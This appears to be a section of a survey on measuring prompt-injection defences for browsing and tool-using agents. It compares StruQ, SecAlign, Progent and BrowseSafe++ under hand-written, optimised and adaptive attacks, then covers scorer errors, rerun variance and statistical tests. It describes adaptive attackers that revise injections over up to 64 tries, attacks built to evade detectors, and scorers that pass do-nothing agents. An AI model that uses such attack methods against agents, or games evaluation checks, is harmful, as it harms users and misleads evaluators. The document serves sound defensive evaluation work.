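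| Model | Hand-written attack | Hand-written, adapted to the defence | Optimised attack | Optimised, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences look excellent against the ordinary hand-written attack, with StruQ slightly ahead, but SecAlign is clearly better against the optimised attacks. These succeeded at a rate of 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign, a gap too large to be chance even with only 50 cases. On the second benchmark, where the optimised attacks ran on 25 cases, both defences mostly failed and SecAlign's lead was much smaller (0.72 against StruQ's 0.88).

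Against the undefended model, the adapted hand-written attack did worse than the original, with its success rate falling from 0.52 to 0.31. Jia and colleagues suggest that its extra length confused the model. An adaptive attack is therefore not always stronger, and a tester should keep the original attack in the comparison. Jia and colleagues' table shows a small rise for StruQ, from 0.03 to 0.09, although they write that adapting this attack didn't raise its success.

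When retested, the detector Attention Tracker caught every ordinary hand-written attack on the larger benchmark but missed between 66% and 96% of the attacks optimised to evade it. A third defence, the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o-mini, had attack success values of 0.68 and 0.75 with the ordinary attack alone. The tests included no version of the model without OpenAI's hierarchy training, so these figures show that the model is vulnerable but not how much the training helped.

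### Narisetty and colleagues' test of rules outside the model

Progent checks each of the agent's actions against a policy and blocks those that the policy doesn't allow, whatever the model has been persuaded to do. It still relies on a language model to write the policy, and that model can update the policy during the task.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They paired eight user tasks in each of three simulated applications with all the benchmark's attacker goals for that application, and ran everything three times. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template aimed at the model that updates the policy.

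| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly lowered the attack success rate for the standard attack. It also reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, so some of the drop in attack success may come from the agent doing less.

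The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is much harder to interpret. It is lower than the standard attack's, and Narisetty and colleagues think the text meant for the policy model may have been less persuasive to the agent itself. They could have tested this explanation by running the adaptive text on the undefended agent, but they did not. If the text had rarely succeeded there too, the 2.6% would reflect a weak attack. Jia and colleagues did run their adapted hand-written attack without a defence, and found that it rarely succeeded there either.

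A real attacker would use whichever text works better, so the mean of the higher figure for each application, 4.8%, is a better summary than 2.6%. The workspace results also lower every mean by a third without distinguishing between the conditions. Over the other two applications, the undefended ASR is 38.7%.

Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as only one data point on a weak model. Their company builds tools based on the same kind of defence, which is another reason for an independent test with a stronger attack.

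### BrowseSafe++ with and without a detector

The adaptive tests in *BrowseSafe++* are closer to web browsing and control the attacker's budget better. For each of 1,024 tasks, an automated attacker starts with the original injection and revises it after every failure, for up to 64 tries. The software resets the test environment before each try, and a fixed program decides whether the attacker achieved its goal.

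Chen and colleagues ran this adaptive attacker against seven models. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, but the attacker's final success rates ranged from 30.66% to 95.41%, and the models ranked in a different order.

| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 adaptive tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

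Claude Sonnet 5 looks four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on the original injections, but after adaptation it is by far the most resistant of the seven models. Kimi K2 falls from joint second place to last. These results compare models, but rankings of defences could change in the same way.

From the original rates, the independent-tries formula predicts attack success rates of 27% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5 after 64 tries. The actual rate was much higher for GPT-5.5, presumably because the attacker learned from its failed tries, and much lower for Sonnet 5, presumably because nearly every attack failed on many of its cases.

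Chen and colleagues also attacked one agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without their own detector. The detector reads each page before the agent does and replaces it with a notice if it finds an injection. The tasks, success rules, search procedure and attacker's starting information were the same in both conditions.

| Tries per task | ASR without detector | ASR with detector | Reduction |
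|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| Up to 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| Up to 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The same detector removes two thirds, a quarter or a tenth of successful attacks, depending on the number of attempts allowed. The reduction in attack success rate is largest at eight attempts, at almost 19 percentage points. A paper could accurately report any one of these rows, but a reader who compared it with another paper's result for a different number of attempts would be misled.

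Several of the paper's authors work at Perplexity, whose business includes AI browsing, and the detector is their own. They still report that it performed badly against a persistent attacker, wrongly flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

They also found that measuring utility can't replace measuring attacks directly. With the detector on, 194 attacks changed something in an application. In 182 of these, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

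### A shared static set and an equal adaptive test

A comparison of defences needs both kinds of test. The static test uses the same attack texts in the same cases for every defence and for the undefended agent, with the same number of tries and the same rule for success. It shows whether a defence stops known attacks, and other teams can add new defences later without searching for attack texts again.

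The static texts should be new to all the defences. BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector just described, was trained on other pages from the same collection as its test pages. It blocked 94.53% of the original injections, but a defence trained on different data would have been at a disadvantage. *BrowseSafe++* partly solves this problem by recording when each real-world injection was observed, so a tester can use only those observed after every defence was finished. This also keeps the set current. By the end of 2025, the researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, location and goal, and they saw another 133 by late September 2026.

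In the adaptive part, each defence faces its own attack, and the tester holds the following equal:

- The attacker's access: whether it sees the agent's answers, the detector's decisions, the policy or the model's weights.
- The number of tries per case, with the ASR reported at several points, such as 1, 8 and 64.
- The money and working time spent on writing and improving the attacks.
- The starting texts and any model that helps to write new ones.

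Attackers should have equal access in both evaluations, and the threat model should determine how much. A stranger who posts a review on a shopping site won't see how somebody else's agent responds to it, but could test different versions on their own account with the same agent product and post only the one that works. If the agent product blocks such testing, allowing 64 tries may be too generous.

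When defences are compared under equal attack budgets, the budget should cover only the attacker's own costs, with the agent's running costs reported separately. Some defences are expensive to run, such as Progent, which needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent. If the budget also had to cover those calls, the attacker would get far fewer tries against Progent, and it would look safer only because it is expensive to run. The attacker should get the full number of tries against every defence.

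The tester can reduce the effect of luck and skill by pooling the texts that worked. After the searches, the tester runs every text that beat one defence against all the other defences and the undefended agent. If a text found while attacking defence A also defeats defence B, it counts as a successful attack on B, even though the search against B missed that weakness. All the defences face the same pool, so none is tested on an easier set of texts. Running the pool on the undefended agent also shows whether a low ASR comes from a strong defence or a weak attack.

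Defences may rank differently under static and adaptive attacks. The static result is more relevant to text that attackers post widely without a particular agent in mind. If an attacker can practise against the product, the adaptive result should determine the ranking, provided that the adaptive attack works well against an undefended agent.

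## Can the automatic scoring be trusted?

Attack success rates (ASRs) and utility figures both depend on a scorer. Most benchmarks automate the scoring because people would take too long to watch thousands of runs. Automatic scorers sometimes reject runs in which the agent did the job and accept runs in which it didn't. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from tasks without an attacker.

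### Six kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer compares the agent's answer with a stored one. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's scoring, describes exact matching and a looser rule that only requires the answer to contain the stored text. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The looser rule can be too lenient, because an agent that copies out everything on the page will probably include the right answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that WebArena passes answers padded with irrelevant material.

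Other scorers check whether the address of the agent's final page matches the expected one. ServiceNow, the software company that maintains WebArena-Verified, the repaired version of WebArena, says this check can pass an agent that opened the right page but never found the value it was supposed to look up. Some scorers read one element of the page, such as a heading, and these break when the layout changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, had broken in this way because the live sites had changed. They say this lowered one agent's score by 28 points, but that figure is better read as an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the agent would have lost 28 points only if it had solved all 13.

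If a task changes a site's data, the scorer can query the database afterwards. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, and it counts these as passed if the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. A query can also be too narrow. Zhu and colleagues note that OSWorld checks only the records relevant to the task, so it would miss an additional harmful action.

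A newer method inspects the requests that the browser sends to the site. This shows what the agent did only if the agent acts in a way the scorer was designed to detect. For example, Chow and colleagues' agent Baya can create a forum post without sending the browser request that the scorer checks for.

In security tests, the scorer can search a log or the agent's output for a planted marker, such as a fake password, but finding the marker doesn't prove that the attack worked. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database hadn't run it. Zhu and colleagues report that this inflated agents' scores by 32.5 points.

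Finally, a language model can judge answers that no fixed rule covers. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model accepted it. The model also accepted an empty reply on tasks with no answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's loose matching and unchecked judge overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They turned such findings into a checklist for benchmark builders and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, a passing score didn't reliably mean that the agent had succeeded.

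### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) looked for the opposite mistake. They checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures to see whether the agents had really failed. Fifty-seven runs came from OSWorld and 93 from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025). They sampled the runs with a fixed random seed, taking from each agent in turn so that no single agent dominated.

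GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed all 150 runs, including the screenshots. They labelled each run as a genuine failure, a valid solution that the scorer had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. If they disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

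| Benchmark | Failures checked | Valid solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate was the same for WebArena and AssistantBench, but for different reasons. WebArena's text matching rejected valid solutions, including a list of book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, so a better scorer wouldn't have helped.

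WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts. OSWorld also checks stored data but rejected 8 valid solutions out of 57, so WorkArena's result doesn't show that checking stored data is more reliable than matching text. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for WebArena runs from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's true rate of wrong verdicts could be as high as 14%.

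The published intervals account only for chance in the choice of runs, not for uncertainty in the labels. Of the verdicts on the 104 runs that everyone labelled, 7.7% were wrong according to the Claude model's labels and 20.2% according to one human group's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 between the two human groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. Agreement on typical runs is probably higher, because the 104 include every run on which the models disagreed.

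Dong and colleagues examined no recorded successes, so their audit can't give a total error rate. If a benchmark recorded 40 successes in 100 tasks for an agent, and 10.7% of the 60 recorded failures were valid solutions, as in the audit, the true total would be about 46. But if 6 of the 40 recorded successes were false, the true total would be about 40, even though the benchmark would have scored about 12 tasks incorrectly.

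### The same scorer on four versions of one agent

A scorer's mistakes matter most for comparisons when they affect one system more than another. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran a GPT-5.5-based agent on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance. People then reviewed every run that the automatic scorer had marked as failed.

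| Setting | Successes, automatic scorer | Successes after review | Share of successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 16% |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 20% |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 25% |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 19% |

According to the automatic scorer, the agent without guidance completes six fewer tasks when given ten more steps. After review, the difference is only one task, so most of the apparent drop came from scoring errors. At 15 steps, the agents with and without guidance tie on the automatic score, but after review the agent with guidance is ahead by three tasks.

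The differences in the last column could be chance, since each task ran only once per setting, and the three-task lead is far from statistically significant. Like Dong and colleagues, the team reviewed only failures, so its corrections could only raise a score. Reviewers overturned 47 of 468 recorded failures, or 10%, which is close to the 10.7% of valid solutions in the five-benchmark audit.

### What WebArena-Verified changed

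*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, December 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and replaced the loose text matching. With the one baseline agent evaluated, the revised benchmark rejected about 11% fewer valid solutions.

The agent now returns a short structured record instead of free text. In it, the agent reports whether it was retrieving information, changing something or navigating, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. The scorer converts common formats to a standard form before comparing, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. An agent that runs out of steps on the right page no longer passes by accident, because it also has to report success.

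WebArena-Verified also changed the instructions. One original task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport near Niagara Falls, which agents interpreted in different ways. The new version asks for the name, state and zip code. ServiceNow illustrates the ambiguity with an old answer that also missed one of the two airports, so a clearer format alone wouldn't have made it correct. Because agents now get clearer instructions, scores on WebArena-Verified aren't comparable with scores on the original, even for the same task number.

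To score changes and navigation, the scorer reads a recording of the traffic between browser and site. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation explains that anyone can use this recording to rescore a run later without the websites, so a team that fixes a fault in the scorer can rescore every defence's runs without more model calls. The scorer uses no language model, so it gives a run the same score each time. Each result also includes a version number and checksums of the scorer's code and the task data, so matching checksums show that two papers used the same rules.

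### Scores that share a name but not a test

Teams that find faults in a benchmark often repair them on their own. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) report in *Surfer 2* that their web agent completed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks, the best result at the time. They had first corrected 71 of the 812 tasks. Some corrections only fixed spelling, but others affected the result, such as changing a reference answer from 24 orders to 21. They also replaced the text matching with a majority vote from five GPT-4.1 calls on each answer.

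To their credit, the researchers disclose all this and also report a score without the 71 corrections, 67.4%. The corrections added 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks. But both scores come from the five judges, so neither shows how the agent would have done under WebArena's own scorer. The judges could have raised or lowered the score, because they are stricter than the original scorer on 176 tasks where the answer only had to contain the right text, and more lenient on 45 that required an exact match. When the researchers claim that even 67.4% beats the previous record, they are therefore comparing scores from different tests. The appendix gives one example for each of five types of correction, which isn't enough for another team to recreate the test.

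The vote also helps less than it would if the judges were independent. If each of five judges had an independent 10% chance of error, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But five calls to the same model with the same evidence aren't independent, and the vote won't correct a mistake they share. Andreux and colleagues themselves put the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5% to 10%.

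WebArena-Verified, a public repair of WebArena, reduces this problem but does not end it, because studies use it differently. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it with its released scorer. Kim and colleagues also use the released scorer, but only on the 789 tasks they could run. Chow and colleagues use the revised instructions on 581 tasks and keep the original WebArena checks for many of them. The official subset of hard tasks has also changed, from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in the release described in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). Some benchmarks also come with more than one scorer. Kara and colleagues chose REAL's language-model judge because they considered it more accurate than the built-in check of stored data, but another team could reasonably choose the built-in check.

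### How scorer errors can reverse a ranking of defences

The same mistakes can affect safety scores. Let $\alpha$ be a defence's true ASR, $m$ the share of successful attacks that the scorer misses, and $f$ the share of resisted attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = \alpha(1-m) + (1-\alpha)f.$$

In an invented example with no false alarms ($f = 0$), 20 of 100 attacks succeed against defence A and 30 of 100 succeed against defence B.

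| | True successes | Scorer misses 20% for both | Scorer misses 20% for A, 60% for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Defence B | 30 | 24 | 12 |

With equal miss rates, both figures are too low, but A still has two thirds as many successful attacks as B. In the last column, B looks better although it is worse. This could happen if the attacker wants a password, the scorer searches only the agent's final answer for it, and defence B works by removing passwords from that answer. An attack that makes the agent type the password into a web form would still succeed, but the scorer wouldn't count it.

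The reversal in this example requires a miss rate above about 47% for B. A smaller difference in miss rates can reverse the ranking only if the true rates are closer together. In Gan and colleagues' study, the share of successes missed ranged from 16% to 25%. If the miss rates of two defences differed by that much, the scorer could reverse their ranking if the true rates were 20% and 22%, but not if they were 20% and 30%.

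False alarms matter more when a defence is strong. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the scorer misses 20% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of resisted ones. The measured ASR is then about 2.8%, and roughly seven in ten of the recorded successes are false. These might include runs in which the agent quoted the planted marker while warning the user about it. A defence that encourages such warnings would have a higher measured ASR even though the attacks failed.

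### Validating a safety judge

The audits described above covered ordinary tasks, so their error rates may not apply to judges of attack success. The CVE-Bench result is more relevant, because its scorer had to recognise successful attacks, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the correction. But in CVE-Bench the agent was the attacker, and the fault was in a log search. A language model that decides whether a hostile page diverted an agent, as in WASP, makes a different and less clearly defined judgement. A paper that relies on such a model should measure the model's errors on the paper's own runs.

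In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a language-model judge is accurate, consistent when it repeats a judgement, and in agreement with people. They also ask that the judge resist manipulation, which matters especially in web-agent safety research because a judge that reads the full trajectory also reads the injected text, and that text might mislead it just as it misled the agent. A program that checks whether a tea towel is in the basket doesn't have this weakness, so a language model should judge only what a program can't.

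When defences are compared, the human check should cover each one separately and include both recorded successes and recorded failures. At least two people should label each run without knowing the defence or the judge's verdict. They also need the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the Claude model found 6 instead of 10.

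The sample of recorded failures has to be fairly large, because even a low error rate across many recorded failures can hide a lot of successful attacks. Suppose a judge records 100 successes and 900 failures for one defence. People check 100 of the failures and find 2 that were actually successes. The best estimate is 18 missed attacks among the 900, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 63. Without this check, the paper would have reported an ASR of 10% when the true figure might be 16%.

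The paper should then report, for each defence:

- The number of runs checked, how the team chose them, and how often the labellers agreed with each other.
- How many recorded successes and how many recorded failures were wrong, with intervals.
- The ASR before and after correction, with the rules for changing a verdict.

A single error rate isn't enough to correct automatic scores. In a worked example, Zhu and colleagues treat wrong passes and wrong failures as equally likely, but when the attack success rate is low, false alarms can outnumber missed attacks even if the false-alarm rate is small.

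Two simple tests can find serious faults before any agent runs. The team can carry out the attacker's goal by hand and confirm that the scorer records a success, then score an agent that does nothing and confirm that the scorer records no success. The second test would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. If the judge is a language model, the paper also needs to give its exact snapshot, prompt and settings, because the provider can change or retire the model. Dong and colleagues, for example, kept the name of the Claude model family they used for labelling, but not the exact version.

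## How many runs are needed before a difference counts?

Even with perfect scoring, two runs of the same case may end differently. If defence A scores a few points better than defence B, the gap may reflect a real difference, luck in those runs, or luck in which cases the benchmark includes.

### Ten runs each of twelve coding agents

The largest measurement of how much results vary by chance between runs comes from coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note that most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it solved. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. In each task, the agent has to fix a reported software fault, and automatic tests check the fix.

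The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5. At that median, two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average, which is enough to create or hide a two-point improvement.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs. In all six comparisons, the standard deviation was the same as or higher than at the model's usual temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. In one harness, the lower temperature also cut a model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which set out many of the statistical methods now used to test language models, advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance.

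Small differences early in a run seem to cause much of the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

### What carries over to browsing

Small early differences should affect web agents in the same way, but the figures of 2.2 to 6.0 points don't apply to them, mainly because the standard deviation of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If web tasks were as unpredictable as these coding tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 3.7 points on WASP's 84 cases. The spread also depends on the success rate. If attacks succeed in only 2% of 84 cases, the standard deviation between runs can't be much more than 1.5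 points.

The finding about temperature only partly carries over. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on desktop tasks at temperature 0, using software that also removes the effect of batching. Two models became more consistent and one became less consistent, but all three still varied between runs. One had an average success rate of 29.3% but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. Some of the remaining variation presumably comes from the environment, and browsers add more through slow page loads and timeouts.

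*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain web agent on WebArena with three agents that carry lessons from one task to the next, running each three times. On the shopping site, the plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini solved 70, 73 and 73 of 187 tasks. The totals differed by at most three, but the agent solved 52 tasks in all three runs and 87 in at least one, so 35 tasks, nearly one in five, changed outcome. Any two runs disagreed on about 23 tasks on average. If a paper lists the attacks a defence "fixed" from a single run, some of those fixes may be due to chance.

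Totals aren't always stable either. On the forum site, the same agent solved 41, 38 and 31 of 106 tasks in three runs at temperature 0, a spread of 9.4 percentage points. With Gemini 3 Flash on that site, the plain agent and one of its rivals had the same average over three runs. The plain agent was one task behind in one run, one ahead in another and level in the third, so a single run could have shown either one ahead or a tie.

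The most extreme example of variation between runs comes from *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 106 long tasks in business software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human-resources task three times and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 on a scale that gives partial credit. The researchers restored the software to the same starting state each time, which rules out leftover changes from earlier runs but not differences in page timing. They chose this task to illustrate the problem, and most results are less erratic. For the four models they tested repeatedly, the best of three scores was on average only about 8 points above a single score. The size of the variation also depends on the scoring rule. No run completed the human-resources task, so all-or-nothing scoring would have counted all three as failures.

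Stronger agents may vary less from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times and scored 90.8% on average, plus or minus 1.8 points. But a score that high leaves little room for variation, and none of the tasks involved an attacker. Attack results can vary more. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of injection attacks on tool-using agents, attacks on the same GPT-4o set-up succeeded 51 times out of 160 in one run and 64 times in another, a difference of 8 percentage points.

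### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over repeated runs. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Suppose a team runs each of $N$ cases $m$ times, with $m \ge k$, and case $i$ has $s_i$ successes and $f_i$ failures. The estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \binom{f_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \binom{s_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

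The fractions count the ways of drawing $k$ of the $m$ recorded runs. If a case succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to draw three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes. The case's pass^3 is therefore 56/120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three runs must include a success.

Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely for the same agent. A plain agent in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks on average, with a pass@3 of 65.4% and a pass^3 of 43.3%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for an agent based on GPT-5.

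If an attacker can retry, the relevant measure is pass@k, counting each successful attack as a success, because the attacker needs only one. This covers only an attacker who repeats the same text, not one who revises it after each failure. Users who need reliability are better served by pass^k, counting each completed task as a success, because someone whose agent pays a monthly bill, for example, needs all twelve payments in a year to go through.

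The share of attacked cases that a defence resists in all $k$ runs is 1 minus the attack's pass@k, so reporting either figure covers both the attacker's and the user's point of view. The attack's pass^k, the share of cases in which it succeeds in all $k$ runs, is a poor measure of safety. An attack that works half the time in every case has a pass^5 of only about 3%, but it succeeds at least once in five runs about 97% of the time.

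### A paired comparison of two defences

Suppose a team tests defences A and B once each on the same 100 attack cases. The attack succeeds in 8 cases against A and in 14 against B.

| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 83 | 9 |
| A fails | 3 | 5 |

The 83 cases that both resist and the 5 that both fail don't help to rank the defences. The evidence is in the 12 cases where they disagree, and A did better in 9 of them. If the defences were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 12 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3:

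$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{3}}{2^{12}} = \frac{598}{4096} \approx 0.15.$$

Two equally good defences would therefore show a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better and equally weak evidence that they are the same. The difference is 6 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.7 to 12.7, so B could be slightly better than A or much worse.

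Using the same cases for both defences makes the comparison more precise, because a case that is hard for both doesn't add noise. The standard error of the 6-point difference is 3.4 points. If the team had tested each defence on a separate set of 100 cases with the same failure rates, the standard error would have been 4.4 points, and they would have needed about 67% more cases to get the same precision. This is another reason to publish the result for every case, since readers can't run a paired test from the two overall percentages alone.

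If every count were tripled, A alone would fail in 9 of 300 different cases and B alone in 27. The failure rates would still be 8% and 14%, but $p$ would fall to about 0.004 and the interval would run from about 2 to 10 points. This would be good evidence that A is better on cases like these.

### Why three runs of 100 cases are not 300 cases

The team could also produce 300 results per defence by running the original 100 cases three times. If each agent behaved the same way on every run, each count would triple as before, and a calculation that treated all 300 results as independent would again give a $p$ of 0.004. But the second and third runs would have added no information, so the correct $p$ would still be 0.15.

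Real agents vary, so reruns do add some information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. For the difference between two defences, with $N$ cases and $R$ runs of each case per defence, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NR},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{case}}$ is how much the true difference varies between cases, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance due to chance within a case. Reruns reduce only the second term, while new cases reduce both. If the two variances were equal in the example, three runs of the same 100 cases would reduce the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.8, and 300 new cases would reduce it to 2.0.

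Repeated runs should therefore count as one unit of evidence per case. The team can average the results for each case and defence, then compare the 100 pairs of averages. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests whether the number of successes per task tends to change in one direction. Enough reruns will show which defence does better on exactly these 100 cases, because $\sigma^2_{\text{case}}$ drops out of that comparison. It still matters for comparing the defences on pages that users will meet outside the benchmark.

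### Zero successful attacks

A defence that resists every attack in a test can still have a considerable failure rate. The usual bound is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of $n$ independent cases succeeds, the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval is

$$U = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

At a true rate of $U$, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no successes at all.

| Successful attacks | Upper bound on the true rate |
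|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 16.8% |
| 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| 0 of 140 | 2.6% |

A defence that never failed in 20 cases could therefore be worse than defence A in the example, which failed in 8 of 100. Bringing the upper bound on the attack success rate below 1% takes 368 cases with no successful attack.

The bound also assumes the cases are independent. If 140 runs consist of 20 cases repeated seven times, and repeats usually end the same way, the bound for new cases is closer to 16.8% than to 2.6%. Saban's 140 runs shared a small set of home-made sites and attack templates, so his 2.6% bound is probably too low for attacks on other sites.

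A few identical results don't rule out a rare failure. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), five models each received 50 prompts three times, and 224 of the 250 model-prompt pairs gave the same result every time. The paper calls this weak evidence of stability, because all three results would still match 97% of the time if each call had a 1% chance of failing.

### Cases that share a site or template

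Benchmark builders often insert one attack template into many pages, or put many tasks on one site. A defence that misses one of these cases will probably miss others like it. If all nine of the cases that only B failed came from one template, the team would have found one weakness in B, not nine, and the McNemar test would overstate the evidence.

For groups of $g$ cases whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of cases is roughly

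$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(g-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 cases from ten templates and a correlation of 0.3 between cases from the same template, the test gives only about as much information as 27 independent cases. A team can account for this by drawing ten templates at random from its ten, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the defences using all the cases from each drawn template. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the choice of templates.

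Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups. WASP has only two sites, which is too few to show how much results vary between sites in general. In that case, it is better to report each site separately and limit the claim to those two. Adding new templates or sites usually improves a benchmark more than adding copies of existing ones.

### Several defences at once

Comparing more defences raises the chance of a false finding. Four defences make six pairs. If all four were equally good and the six tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one pair showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The tests share data, so the real figure is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

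Holm's correction keeps the overall chance of any false positive at 5% or less. With three comparisons, the smallest $p$ must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05, and testing stops at the first one that misses its limit. If the values are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the 0.004 counts, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and testing stops there. A team can keep more statistical power by naming one main comparison in advance, such as its own defence versus the best earlier defence, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

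*PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for tool-using agents, includes most of these precautions in its plan. It specifies identical cases and settings, exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, and resampling of whole tasks when several attacks share a task. Its tables contain only point estimates, so it doesn't call any difference statistically significant.

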